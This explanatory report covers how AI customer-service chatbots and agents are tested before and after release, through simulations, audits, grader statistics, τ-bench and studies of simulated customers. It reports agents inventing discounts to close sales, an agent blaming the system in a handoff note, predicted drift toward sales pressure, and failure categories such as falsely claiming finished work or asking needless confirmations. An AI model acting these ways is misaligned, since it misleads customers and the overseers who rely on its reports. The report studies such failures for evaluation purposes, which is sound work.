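# Testing AI-generated messages in simulation and reviewing the algorithms behind them

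## What message simulations and algorithm reviews do

An AI communication system is software that writes messages to people using a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce new text. Shops use such systems to answer customers, hospitals to draft replies to patients, and political campaigns to write to voters. Organisations commonly check these systems in two ways. In a message simulation, the system writes messages that reach no real recipient, and a person or a program judges them before the system is released. In an algorithm review, the organisation or an outside auditor re-examines the system after release.

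How easily staff can stop a bad message depends on how the system sends it. A chatbot sends its answers directly, so the customer reads them seconds after the model produces them. Other systems write drafts that a person edits or approves before they go out. Campaign and marketing systems often write a single text, or a few variants, for thousands of readers. Staff have time to check the text beforehand, but an error they overlook reaches every recipient. *Enhancing transparency in AI-powered customer engagement* (DeZao, 2024) calls a system "human-in-the-loop" if it can decide nothing without a person's check, and "human-over-the-loop" if a person can override its decision. By these definitions, drafted replies are human-in-the-loop, while a chatbot is human-over-the-loop at best, because nobody can take back an answer the customer has already read.

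### A simulation before release

Suppose an online shop uses a chatbot to handle returns. Customers can return unwanted goods within 30 days for a refund. If goods prove faulty within a year, the shop offers a replacement but no refund. The shop has written these rules into the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model before any user writes to it. It now wants to move the chatbot to a newer model, called the candidate model, and to know how that model will treat customers before any customer uses it.

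A simulation starts from a scenario, such as a customer who wants a refund for a leaking kettle bought 34 days ago. The chatbot could fail by applying the 30-day limit and refusing all help, or by promising a refund that the rules forbid. The shop needs many such scenarios. If their mix resembles what customers really ask, the share of failures is an estimate of the share to expect in use. If the shop has picked hard cases on purpose, the failures reveal weak spots, but their share is a poor guide to ordinary traffic. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026), who test customer-service agents at the bank Nubank, advise keeping the two kinds of run apart for this reason. DeZao suggests building simulations from customer profiles that resemble the existing customers and from samples of past interactions.

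Someone or something has to play the customer. The simplest option is a script, a fixed series of lines that stays the same for every version of the chatbot. A script cannot react, so if the chatbot asks for the order number, the next line may be another complaint about the leak. A simulated user, a language model instructed to play the customer, does react, but it often writes and behaves unlike real customers. The shop can also use conversation replay, which removes the old system's last answer from a real past conversation and has the candidate model answer instead. The customer's words are real, but the test ends with the new answer because nobody knows how the customer would have replied to it.

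The chatbot also depends on tools and records. To answer the kettle customer, it must look up the order, and it may call a function that prints a return label or pays out money. In the simulation, the shop replaces these with stand-ins, such as an invented order record with a delivery date 34 days back and a payment function that reports success without moving any money. The stand-ins must be consistent, so that an order doesn't change between two lookups. They also limit what the test covers. Alcobaça and colleagues point out that Nubank's simulation leaves out the real systems behind the tools, and therefore also their slow responses, lasting changes to records and unwanted side effects. Simulation fidelity is the general term for how closely a test setting matches the real one in its users, tools, data and software.

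A grader, which can be a person, a rule or another model, then decides whether each message passes or fails. A rule can check that the chatbot never called the payment function for an order older than 30 days, but it would miss a sentence that promises the money "within a few days", which a person would notice. A model with written criteria can read thousands of conversations overnight, but it also makes errors.

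The last step is to set the rule for release. The shop should do this before it sees any results, because a team that chooses the threshold afterwards can always find one that its candidate meets. The rule might require that the candidate promise no forbidden refund in 1,000 simulated conversations, and that it give no more wrong answers of other kinds than the current model does in the same scenarios under the same grader. A candidate that passes need not be fully released. In Nubank's procedure, it only becomes eligible for an A/B test, in which some real users get the new version, others get the old one, and the company compares their reactions.

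### A review after release

Suppose the candidate passes and goes live in March, and the shop reviews it in June. The shop now reviews production traffic, the real conversations that a released system has with its users. It draws 1,000 of these at random to estimate how often the chatbot fails. It also collects every conversation that led to a complaint or a large payment. This second set has a much higher share of failures than ordinary traffic, so the shop can use it to find out what goes wrong but not to estimate how often.

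The comparison with the earlier results is valid only if both sets of results were measured the same way. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI freezes its graders' instructions before a release and runs the same graders on production traffic afterwards. The researchers then check whether a type of failure missing from their list has appeared, whether the known failures have become more or less common as the simulation predicted, and how close the predicted rates were to the real ones.

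The shop might find wrong answers in 10 of 1,000 simulated conversations in March, but in 40 of 1,000 real ones in June. The simulation may have had low fidelity from the start. The chatbot may have changed, for instance because a colleague edited the system prompt in April. Or customers may have begun to ask about things the scenarios never mentioned, such as a new range of furniture. Changes after the last test, in the system's behaviour or in what its users ask of it, are called drift. To narrow down the causes, the shop can rerun the March scenarios on the June chatbot. If wrong answers have risen there too, the system has changed. If they are still at about 10 in 1,000, the cause is more likely a change in what customers ask or a problem with the original simulation.

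Depending on the finding, the shop may correct the system prompt, go back to the old model, stop the chatbot from paying out money, or write to the customers who got wrong answers. In any case, it should add the furniture questions to its scenarios so that the next candidate is tested on them.

The June review is a periodic algorithm review if it happens because three months have passed, and a change-triggered review if it happens because someone changed the model, its instructions, its data or the software that runs it. A shop that reviews only once a year could run a faulty system prompt for eleven months. If it reviews only after its own changes, it would miss the furniture questions, since nobody at the shop changed the chatbot, and any change a supplier made without telling it. A change-triggered review also depends on someone recognising that the change matters, which is easy for a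 new model and harder for one line added to a prompt.

The reviewers can be the team that built the chatbot, another department, or outsiders. Internal reviewers have the logs and know the system, but they have an interest in a good result. An independent auditor has less stake in the result but usually has less access. Williams and colleagues tested a partial remedy in which outsiders replay conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, instead of a company's private ones. The forecasts were weaker than those from recent private data but still informative, which is encouraging for general chatbots. An auditor of the returns chatbot would still need the shop's own conversations, because no public collection covers its customers, goods or rules.

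### Where the checks sit in a system's life

Researchers on organisational governance had included both checks in their work before today's kind of chatbot became common. *Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues, 2022) proposed the Hourglass Model, which has three layers. The top layer holds outside demands on an organisation: laws, ethical principles and pressure from customers or investors. These pass through a narrow middle layer, the organisation's strategy, values and risk tolerance, to the bottom layer, the individual AI system. The paper sets out 67 tasks for the bottom layer and places them along the system's life cycle. The tasks that concern testing and review fall into four stages.

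| Stage | Tasks in the Hourglass Model | For the returns chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and design | Define the intended use, the users and the people whom the system affects | Returns only, for customers of the shop |
| Building and interpretation | Set the performance figures that the system must reach before release; plan version control, monitoring and "health checks" | Write down the release rule and the dates of the reviews |
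| Verification and validation | Test the system, in many cases in a simulation environment with real-world inputs from outside the training data; then approve or reject it | Run the 1,000 conversations; the manager responsible decides |
| Operation and monitoring | Control new versions, monitor performance and carry out regular health checks | Test again after each change; review every three months |

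The "health checks" are periodic algorithm reviews. Mäntymäki and colleagues justify them on the grounds that performance decays over time and that the business, technology and law around a system change. Besides the system's output, a health check re-examines the intended use, the users, the technical environment, the performance figures, the monitoring and the procedure for health checks itself. Change-triggered review corresponds to version control, which requires a separate quality check and approval for every update. The system's owner is the named person responsible for each task and must act when a check finds a problem.

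The model includes "regular" checks but doesn't specify how often to run them, how many test cases to use, or what failure rate is acceptable. The researchers developed it with companies and tested it with one large Finnish financial firm, and they called for case studies of how organisations carry out such governance in practice. This report uses the model to show where checks belong. The number of messages each check must cover has to be calculated separately.

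### What a clean result proves

Suppose a system fails in a share p of its messages, and the shop runs n independent tests. One test misses the failure with probability 1 − p, and all n tests miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one test shows the failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If the chatbot promises a forbidden refund once in 100,000 messages, 1,000 tests have about a 1% chance of showing it. The shop would need about 300,000 tests for a 95% chance.

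The same formula also gives the highest failure rate compatible with n tests without a failure. At 95% confidence, this is the rate p at which n tests would have only a 5% chance of producing no failures, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, the solution is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 clean tests, the true rate may still be as high as 3 in 1,000, or 3,000 failures in a million messages.

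| Tests | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 failure | Chance of seeing a 1-in-100,000 failure | Failures per million still possible after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.1% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 10% | 300 |
| 300,000 | practically 100% | 95% | 10 |

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that clean results are good evidence about common failures and almost none about rare ones, and that an organisation can calculate where the boundary lies before it starts testing. A run of 299 clean tests is enough to rule out a failure rate of 1% at the usual 5% risk of error. Kaur also considers how well 520 tests can distinguish a system from one that fails half as often. If the failure rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result is about 14 times as likely from the better system. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it is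 only 1.3 times as likely, so it hardly changes anyone's estimate.

Rare failures matter because released systems write so many messages. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates the expected number of failures in deployed models by multiplying the number of messages by the failure rate. A shop that sends a million messages a year, with a forbidden promise in 1 of every 100,000, should expect ten such promises a year, even though a test of 1,000 conversations had a 99% chance of showing none. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that queries in deployment often outnumber those in testing by orders of magnitude, so tests can miss failures even when both sets of queries come from the same source. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations,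 which even a simulation of 1 million would probably miss. By the formula, the chance of seeing it is about 10%.

All these figures assume that the tests are independent. A thousand conversations that vary the story of the leaking kettle amount to far fewer than a thousand independent tests. Repeating a test is still useful, because a model can answer the same message differently each time. In the experiments behind *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), models gave failing answers about 5.5% of the time even at the setting meant to remove randomness from their output, and estimates based on one or a few runs per prompt were too low. A shop therefore needs many different scenarios and several runs of each.

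The more important assumption is that the tests resemble real use. The p in the formula is the failure rate in the test setting. If real customers write in half-sentences, switch languages or send three questions at once, and the simulated ones do not, the failure rate in production may be many times higher, and more tests of the same kind will not reveal it. The 3/n bound applies to the population the tests came from. A review that randomly samples production traffic, as the June review did, has an advantage over any simulation because its bound applies to real use.

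### Errors by the grader

Now suppose the grader is a model that can make mistakes. It catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of good messages. If the shop's chatbot has sent 100,000 messages, of which 10 contain a forbidden promise, the grader will catch 9 of those 10 and wrongly flag about 100 of the 99,990 good messages. If the shop counts all of these roughly 109 flags as failures, it will believe that its chatbot fails about eleven times as often as it does.

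The general relation, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, is

flagged share = s × r + (1 − c) × (1 − r)

where r is the true failure rate, s the share of real failures that the grader catches (its sensitivity) and c the share of good messages that it rightly passes (its specificity). Anyone who knows s and c can solve the equation for r, a correction that the statisticians Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to estimate s and c, by having people label a sample of messages and comparing their labels with the grader's.

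When failures are rare, a small error in the assumed rate of wrong flags can greatly distort the corrected estimate. If the grader wrongly flags 0.11% of good messages and the shop believes the figure is 0.1%, the corrected estimate is about 21 failures instead of 10. A sample of 1,000 labelled messages is too small to distinguish the two rates, since it would contain about one wrong flag at either rate. In practice, it is better for a person to read all 109 flagged messages, which takes an afternoon and identifies the 9 real failures among them. This still misses the tenth failure, which is among the 99,891 unflagged messages.

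In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their own company's chatbot, which takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of 100 automatically generated conversations, the automatic pass-or-fail check flagged none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. By the rule of three, a check that catches 0 of 23 defects has a true catch rate of at most about 13%. The Rogan–Gladen correction cannot recover the true defect rate here, because zero flags give it no information to work with.

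The cause was partly how the checks were set up. In a related set of 220 conversations, a model acting as grader noted a suspected bug in 125. It could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so 113 of its 114 notes about order confirmations or the contents of the shopping cart ended up under brand voice. The pass-or-fail check ignored these scores and tested only for crashes, missing replies and breaches of a few fixed rules. The batches are small and come from one company, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. But any organisation can make the same mistake, and can check for it with little effort by planting a few known failures among its test messages and seeing whether the release is blocked.

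## Customer-service agents tested on simulated customers

Researchers call a chatbot an agent if it can also use tools to look up and change records, as the returns chatbot can. Companies often test agents on simulated customers, and the results are useful only if the simulated customers behave enough like real ones. Three studies from 2026 checked whether they do, two by replacing the simulator with people and one by using real sales conversations.

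### How τ-bench works

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced *τ-bench*, which became a widely used test of customer-service agents. They built it at Sierra, a company that sells such agents. The test has 115 tasks in an invented online shop and 50 at an invented airline. The shop's database holds 500 customers, 50 types of product and 1,000 orders.

A language model, originally GPT-4, plays the customer. For each task, it receives an instruction that describes who the customer is, what they want and what they would accept instead. It sees the conversation but not the agent's tool calls, and it ends the conversation with a stop marker. The agent never sees the instruction. It has the shop's policy as its system prompt and 15 tools, seven of which change the database. At each step, it either writes to the customer or calls a tool, up to a limit of 30 steps. The tools enforce some of the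 policy's rules, for example by rejecting a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. They don't check others, such as getting a clear "yes" before any change, so the agent has to follow those itself.

After the conversation, a program compares the database with the state that correct handling would have produced. It also searches the agent's messages for any facts that the customer asked for, such as the amount of a refund. The score is

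r = r_action × r_output

where both factors are 0 or 1, so the agent fails if either the database or the information is wrong. This only works if each task has exactly one right outcome. Yao and colleagues therefore ran every shop task more than 40 times, inspected those with few or no successes, and rewrote instructions that were ambiguous.

In one shop task, the simulated user plays Yusuf Rossi, who wants to exchange two items from a delivered order. He wants a keyboard with clicky switches and a thermostat that works with Google's smart-home system instead of Apple's. If the shop has no full-size clicky keyboard with coloured lighting, he will take one without lighting. He also wants to settle everything at once. The policy allows only one exchange per order, so the agent must include both items in a single call to the exchange tool.

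Yao and colleagues include a conversation in which GPT-4o, as the agent, fails this task. The customer mentions a couple of exchanges at the start but then describes only the keyboard. The agent finds that his preferred model is out of stock, offers two others, gets his confirmation and exchanges the keyboard immediately. This changes the order's status from "delivered" to "exchange requested". The customer then brings up the thermostat. The agent finds a suitable one and calls the exchange tool again, but the call fails because the order's status is no longer "delivered". The agent transfers the case to a human with a note that blames the system. The task fails because the database contains one exchange instead of two.

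A grader who read the agent's messages one at a time could easily have missed the mistake, because most were polite and accurate. The agent should have asked whether the customer had named all the items, as the policy required. The simulated user agreed to the first exchange without knowing the rule, but Yao and colleagues point out that real customers don't know a shop's rules either.

The researchers also measured how consistently an agent handles the same task. Their measure, pass^k, is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k trials of the same task, averaged over the tasks. If the agent succeeded in c of n trials, the estimate for that task is

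C(c, k) / C(n, k)

which is the share of all possible groups of k trials that contain only successes. GPT-4o, the best agent in 2024, solved 61% of the shop tasks in a single trial, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If every task had had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been only about 2%. The agent must therefore have been reliable on some tasks and much weaker on others, and a developer can look for the cause in the weak ones.

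A pass is limited evidence that the agent follows rules. When Yao and colleagues removed the shop's policy from the system prompt, GPT-4o's success rate fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, so common sense was enough for most of the tasks it solved. Removing the airline's policy, whose rules on baggage and cancellation are harder to guess, lowered the rate from 33.2% to 10.8%. An agent that made the right change to an order without first asking the customer would also pass the final check.

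The scores are two years old, but the method is still in use. *T1-Bench* (2026) pairs a simulated customer with an agent that has tools, across a wider range of services. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench in which the customer can also use tools, as people do when they follow instructions from technical support.

### People in the simulator's place

Zhou, Sun and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran τ-bench with 451 people in the United States playing the customers. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, which gave 495 conversations. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was always OpenAI's GPT-5.2, so any difference in the results came from the customers.

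People wrote less than GPT-4o and gave information more slowly. In a task about returning an air purifier, the participant typed only a name and postcode when the agent asked for them, and wasn't sure when asked which order it was. The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o answered the same questions in full, friendly sentences and finished in three turns. Across all tasks, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. People used words such as "please" or "thanks" in 15.3% of their messages, and GPT-4o used them in 49%. When the agent pulled up the wrong booking in an airline task, the participant bluntly repeated that it was wrong, while GPT-4o apologised and suggested how to continue.

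To compare the simulators, Zhou and colleagues combined six measures into the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

D1 to D4 describe the customer's behaviour. Each is an average of several simple counts, such as the share of short messages. For a count with value M for the model and H for people, the score is

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

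which is 100 if the two are equal and falls as they move apart. GPT-4o's 1% of short messages against 29% scores about 7, and its 49% of polite messages against 15.3% scores about 48.

ECE, the expected calibration error, measures the gap between the agent's success rates with people and with the simulator. The researchers sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty, calculate the gap at each level, and average the gaps, giving more weight to levels with more tasks. For Eval, the model and the participants rate the same conversations, and the score falls as their ratings diverge.

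| Part of the index | What it compares | Between groups of people | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | Style, such as length and politeness | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 |
| D2 | How much information each message gives | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 |
| D3 | Questions and expressions of doubt | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 |
| D4 | Frustration, accusations, changes of approach | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 |
| 100 × (1 − ECE) | The agent's success at each level of difficulty | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 |
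| Eval | Ratings of the conversation | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 |
| USI | Average of the six | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulators. Comparing the groups of participants with each other gave a score of 92.7, which is a realistic maximum for a simulator. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, below the much older GPT-3.5-turbo at 62.1. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or to sound human scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

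The index gives all six parts equal weight, which may not suit a particular company. GPT-4o matched people less closely than DeepSeek-V3.1 overall, but slightly more closely on the agent's success rate. A shop that wants to estimate how often its chatbot fails should look at the success rate first.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators create an "easy mode" for agents, because they provide information early and cooperate even when the agent makes mistakes. The agent succeeded less often with the specially trained models than with people, but the researchers attribute this to the models' difficulty in following the instructions, not to greater realism.

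### When customers disagree with the automatic grade

After each conversation, participants said whether the agent had completed their task. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automatic check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Participants were therefore about as likely to judge a conversation successful when it failed the check as when it passed.

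Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that the automatic check misses much of what matters to customers. It accepts only one final database, although a customer may be happy with another solution. It also gives the same score to a completed task and a correct refusal, but a customer who leaves without a refund may well call the task unsuccessful even though the agent did what the shop wanted. The survey had a separate answer for when a rule prevented the agent from helping and the agent explained this clearly, and 81% of the conversations given that answer passed the automatic check.

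The participants' verdicts can also be wrong. Someone who asked for a refund to a gift card might not notice that the agent had sent it to a credit card, but the database comparison would reveal the error. The tasks contain errors too. In the original study, Yao and colleagues read 40 failed conversations and traced four to mistyped or ambiguous instructions, and Zhou and colleagues mention later audits that found more faults in the tasks and the scoring. A shop should therefore keep the database check for money and orders and ask people separately whether the agent helped them.

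A language model can't simply replace participants in the survey. When GPT-5.1 filled in the same survey, it rated the agent as far more human-like than participants did. It also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again and slightly lower ratings for task completion.

### Differences between groups of customers

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared groups of participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, because an average over all participants can hide large differences among them. They divided the Americans by age and by dialect, comparing White speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Most of the nine groups had about 40 people. Each participant handled four of 18 τ-bench shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent.

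Before involving people, the researchers tested how much the choice of simulator matters. They kept the agent the same and had four models play the customers in all 115 shop tasks. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a difference of about 9 points. Part of this may be chance, since results varied by about 3 points between runs, and the newer model may have seen the published tasks during training. Still, a shop that updates its simulator and chatbot at the same time could think the chatbot had improved when the simulated customers had only become easier to serve.

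With people in the United States, the agent succeeded in 45.2% of the tasks. The rate was 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the tasks. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, where the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although this age group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria, success rates ranged from 43.5% to 46.2%. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

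On the same 18 tasks, the agent succeeded 50.0% of the time with simulated users. This is almost the same as its success rate with speakers of Standard American English, but about 11 percentage points higher than its rate with speakers of African American Vernacular English. A company that checked its simulator only against the first group would think the simulated rate was accurate.

The study doesn't establish what caused the gap. Message length and politeness don't explain it, because both were similar in the two groups of Americans. The agent chose the right action but got its details wrong in 39.0% of conversations with speakers of African American Vernacular English, compared with 25.2% for the other group. Dialect is a plausible cause, but the groups may also have differed in ways the researchers did not measure.

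### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Zhou and colleagues found that testing with simulated users mostly inflated success rates. Seshadri and colleagues found that it underestimated success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Their agent succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants on tasks it never solved with simulated users, but with only 39.0% on tasks it solved 60% of the time with simulated users.

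Part of the pessimism comes from how Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks. They ran each task five times with a simulated user and put those with no successes in the hardest group. That group's simulated success rate was zero, so its rate with people could only be equal or higher. Some tasks will also have landed there by bad luck, since an agent that solves a task 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row (0.8^5). The easiest group has the opposite problem, because no success rate can be higher than 100%. The drop from 60% to 39.0% in another group is better evidence of real optimism because neither limit explains it, but that group had only three tasks.

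Zhou and colleagues measured difficulty by averaging over all their simulators, so luck in a few runs mattered less. Their main comparison also uses overall success rates, in which errors in opposite directions cancel out. The studies differed in several other ways.

| | Zhou and colleagues | Seshadri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o |
| Tasks | All 165, shop and airline | 18 from the shop, three at each of six levels of difficulty |
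| Participants | 451 in the United States | Nine groups in four countries |
| Customer's personality in the instruction | Kept | Removed |
| Simulators compared with people | 31 | GPT-4o |
| Success with people | 63.6% | 45.2% (United States) |
| Success with simulators | Up to 77.8% | 50.0% |

In both studies, the overall success rate with American participants was lower than with the simulators in the last row. The size of the difference depends on the agent, the tasks and the simulator, so a company can't correct its own results by subtracting the difference found in either study.

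Participants in both studies were also playing a role, which is a serious weakness. They had not bought the air purifier and would not lose money if the return failed, so they may have been more patient or less careful than real customers. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated users. Real customers cause confusion too, but they usually know what they bought and what they want. If a participant overlooks one preference in the instructions, the wrong item ends up in the database and the agent fails, even though the participant may be content. Some of the gap between people and simulators may therefore reflect how carefully each follows instructions.

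Zhou and colleagues tried to limit this problem by having GPT-5 remove conversations in which participants had played their part badly. In a sample of 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that one of the researchers had accepted. The filter could also remove conversations in which participants were careless in the way real customers are.

### Customers who decide not to buy

A participant who has to return an air purifier can't decide that it isn't worth the trouble, as a real customer can. Sales agents meet many customers who lose interest. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, studied this at a matchmaking service in China, where an AI sales agent had held 2,790 conversations with real customers. The customers were parents looking for partners for their adult children, and they ended up paying in 793 of the conversations.

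Chen's method resembles conversation replay, except that the model replaces the customer instead of the agent. The model receives a real conversation up to a certain point, along with facts about the parent such as age and location, and writes the parent's next message. Another model then labels this message and the parent's real one with one of five stages each (resisting, exploring, engaging, considering or deciding). Chen numbers the stages from 0 to 4 and subtracts the real customer's stage from the simulated one's, so a positive result means the simulated customer is closer to buying.

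Chen compared real and simulated messages at three points in each of 374 conversations. The difference averaged +0.09 for people who later paid and +0.40 for people who did not. Among the non-buyers, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, against 13.5% of the simulated ones. The share that showed the customer considering a purchase was 21.9% in the real messages and 40.1% in the simulated ones. In both cases, 4.3% of messages were at the deciding stage, so the simulator didn't invent sales. It made people who were losing interest seem to be considering a purchase. For example, one real parent wrote only that they were busy, while the simulated parent asked about the price.

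The gap between buyers and non-buyers grew during the conversation and was largest near the end. The simulator was also less accurate about buyers than their average suggests. It made them seem too interested early and midway through the conversation and not interested enough late in it, and these errors largely cancelled out in the average.

An agent trained on simulated customers may learn to pressure them. After a sales pitch, 75.2% of the simulated customers' messages showed them considering the purchase, compared with 45.3% of real customers' messages. After a neutral question, the figures were similar, at 4.7% and 3.5%. If a developer compares an agent that pitches early with one that first asks what the customer needs, and rewards signs of interest, the agent that pitches will get far more reward than it would with real people. An agent that pushes for a decision would also be rewarded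 too much, because simulated customers resisted in 10.7% of cases and real ones in 18.9%. Training on these rewards would then produce more pitches and more pressure.

Chen did not train an agent to show this, so it remains a prediction. *Sell More, Play Less* (2026) reports a related problem in another test of sales agents on simulated customers. The agents sometimes invented discounts to close a sale, despite instructions to keep to the script.

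The study is also limited to one service in one country, where parents may refuse politely and indirectly. A language model assigned the stages and no person checked them, although the result held when a model from a different company labelled them. The method also needs a real message to compare with, so it can't measure the moment when a customer stops replying, which may be the most important moment for a sales agent.

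### Attempts to repair a simulator

Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5-mini behave more like a real customer by prompting it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the new prompt lowered its User-Sim Index from 70.9 to 64.6.

Some of the simulated customer's behaviour improved. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% among people on these tasks. But the share of messages expressing doubt rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% among people. The simulated customer also showed less emotion than before, despite being told to show frustration. The error in the agent's success rate rose from 0.18 to 0.29. The researchers caution that one small experiment doesn't prove that prompting can't work.

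Chen told the simulated parents that they could be uninterested, impatient or unresponsive. This moved the average bias from +0.24 to −0.04, so a company that checked only the average would have thought the simulator was fixed. But all the simulated parents had become more resistant. The simulator was now nearly accurate for non-buyers and too negative for buyers, and the gap between the two groups hardly changed.

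Seshadri and colleagues limited how often the simulated user could be polite. The simulator's results moved closer to those of speakers of African American Vernacular English and participants in India and Kenya, but further from those of speakers of Standard American English and participants in Nigeria. The researchers also gave the simulated users names and home cities from each country. This improved the match for India, worsened it for Kenya and made little difference for Nigeria. There were only 18 tasks, each run five times, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

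Some companies build simulated customers from their own records instead. Cresta (2026), which sells customer-service software, offers simulated customers modelled on a client's past conversations. It says that it tests their realism by asking people and models to tell simulated conversations from real ones. This test shows whether simulated customers sound real, but Chen's results suggest that a company should also check whether simulated customers give up, complain or buy as often as real ones do.

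### Combining simulators with people

Zhou and colleagues criticize simulators but recommend that developers keep using them, because they are fast and can repeat the same test for many versions of an agent. In 2024, a τ-bench shop conversation cost about 61 cents, including the simulated customer. Participants in Seshadri and colleagues' study took about ten minutes per task, so people would need more than 27 hours to complete all 165 tasks once. According to destinationCRM's *NiCE Cognigy Unveils Simulator*, one commercial product can run thousands of simulated conversations on a schedule, so a company could repeat its tests after every change to a prompt.

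Simulators are most useful for finding specific faults. If an agent exchanges Yusuf Rossi's keyboard before asking about other items, a developer can correct the prompt and run the same task 40 more times. The fault is real even if the simulated customer is unusually polite. Someone should still read the failed conversations first, since Seshadri and colleagues traced 40.0% of the simulated failures to the simulated user. Comparisons between versions can also be sound if the simulator overstates both versions' performance equally. Chen's results show that this is less likely if one version applies more sales pressure.

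Zhou and colleagues propose that developers use simulators to compare agents broadly, then have people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks covering every area of the service. The developers should report whether the agents' ranking and the main conclusions stay the same. If they use human conversations to improve the simulator, they should set others aside to evaluate it.

The smaller the difference a company wants to detect, the more conversations it needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one between 63.6% and 77.8%, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, it would need about 160 conversations with people and as many with the simulator. For a gap between 45% and 50%, it would need nearly 1,600 of each. These figures assume independent conversations and apply to a single group of customers, so a company that wants to compare dialects or age groups needs enough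 people in each.

The results for shops, airlines and matchmaking may not carry over to other services. Simulated patients, for instance, would need their own comparison with real patients. A company with many past conversations can replay them with a new model, as OpenAI does before a release, instead of inventing customers.

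## OpenAI's replay of past conversations before a release

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, can test a new model on messages that real people sent to an older one. Language models that play customers tend to be too polite and patient, and using real messages avoids this problem. In June 2026, Williams and colleagues published a study of how well this method, which they call deployment simulation, predicts a model's failures after its release.

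### From sampled conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. **Sample.** The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest.
2. **Regenerate.** The candidate model writes the next answer, in a setting as close as possible to the live product.
3. **Audit.** An automated search looks through the new answers for kinds of failure that the company doesn't yet track.
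4. **Forecast.** The researchers add any new failures to their list, freeze the grader's instructions for each one and count how often it occurs. The resulting rate is the forecast.
5. **Measure again.** After the release, the same graders check production traffic, and the researchers compare the real rates with the forecasts.

If a customer sent the returns chatbot three messages about a leaking kettle, the candidate model might see all three, along with the old chatbot's first two answers, and write the third answer itself.

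The fifth step compares the simulation's forecast with the findings of a later review. For the returns shop, the June review would then also show how far off the March forecast was, and so how much to trust the next one.

Williams and colleagues write the forecast as

r_c(X → Y)

where X is the candidate, Y is the model whose users wrote the conversations, and c is a type of failure. It is the share of X's answers that show failure c when X answers Y's users. Without the arrow, r_c(X) is the share among X's own answers once it is in use. For GPT-5.4, which followed GPT-5.2, the forecast was r_c(GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.2) and the rate to predict was r_c(GPT-5.4).

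### The conversations and the competing forecasts

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after automatically removing information that could identify users. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, from two weeks in March, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer.

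For GPT-5.4, the researchers tracked 20 categories of failure. Eleven concern what the model writes, such as hate, harassment or unsafe advice about self-harm. The other nine mostly concern honesty and effort, such as claiming to have finished an unfinished task or asking for needless confirmation. The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, judged only the last answer in each conversation.

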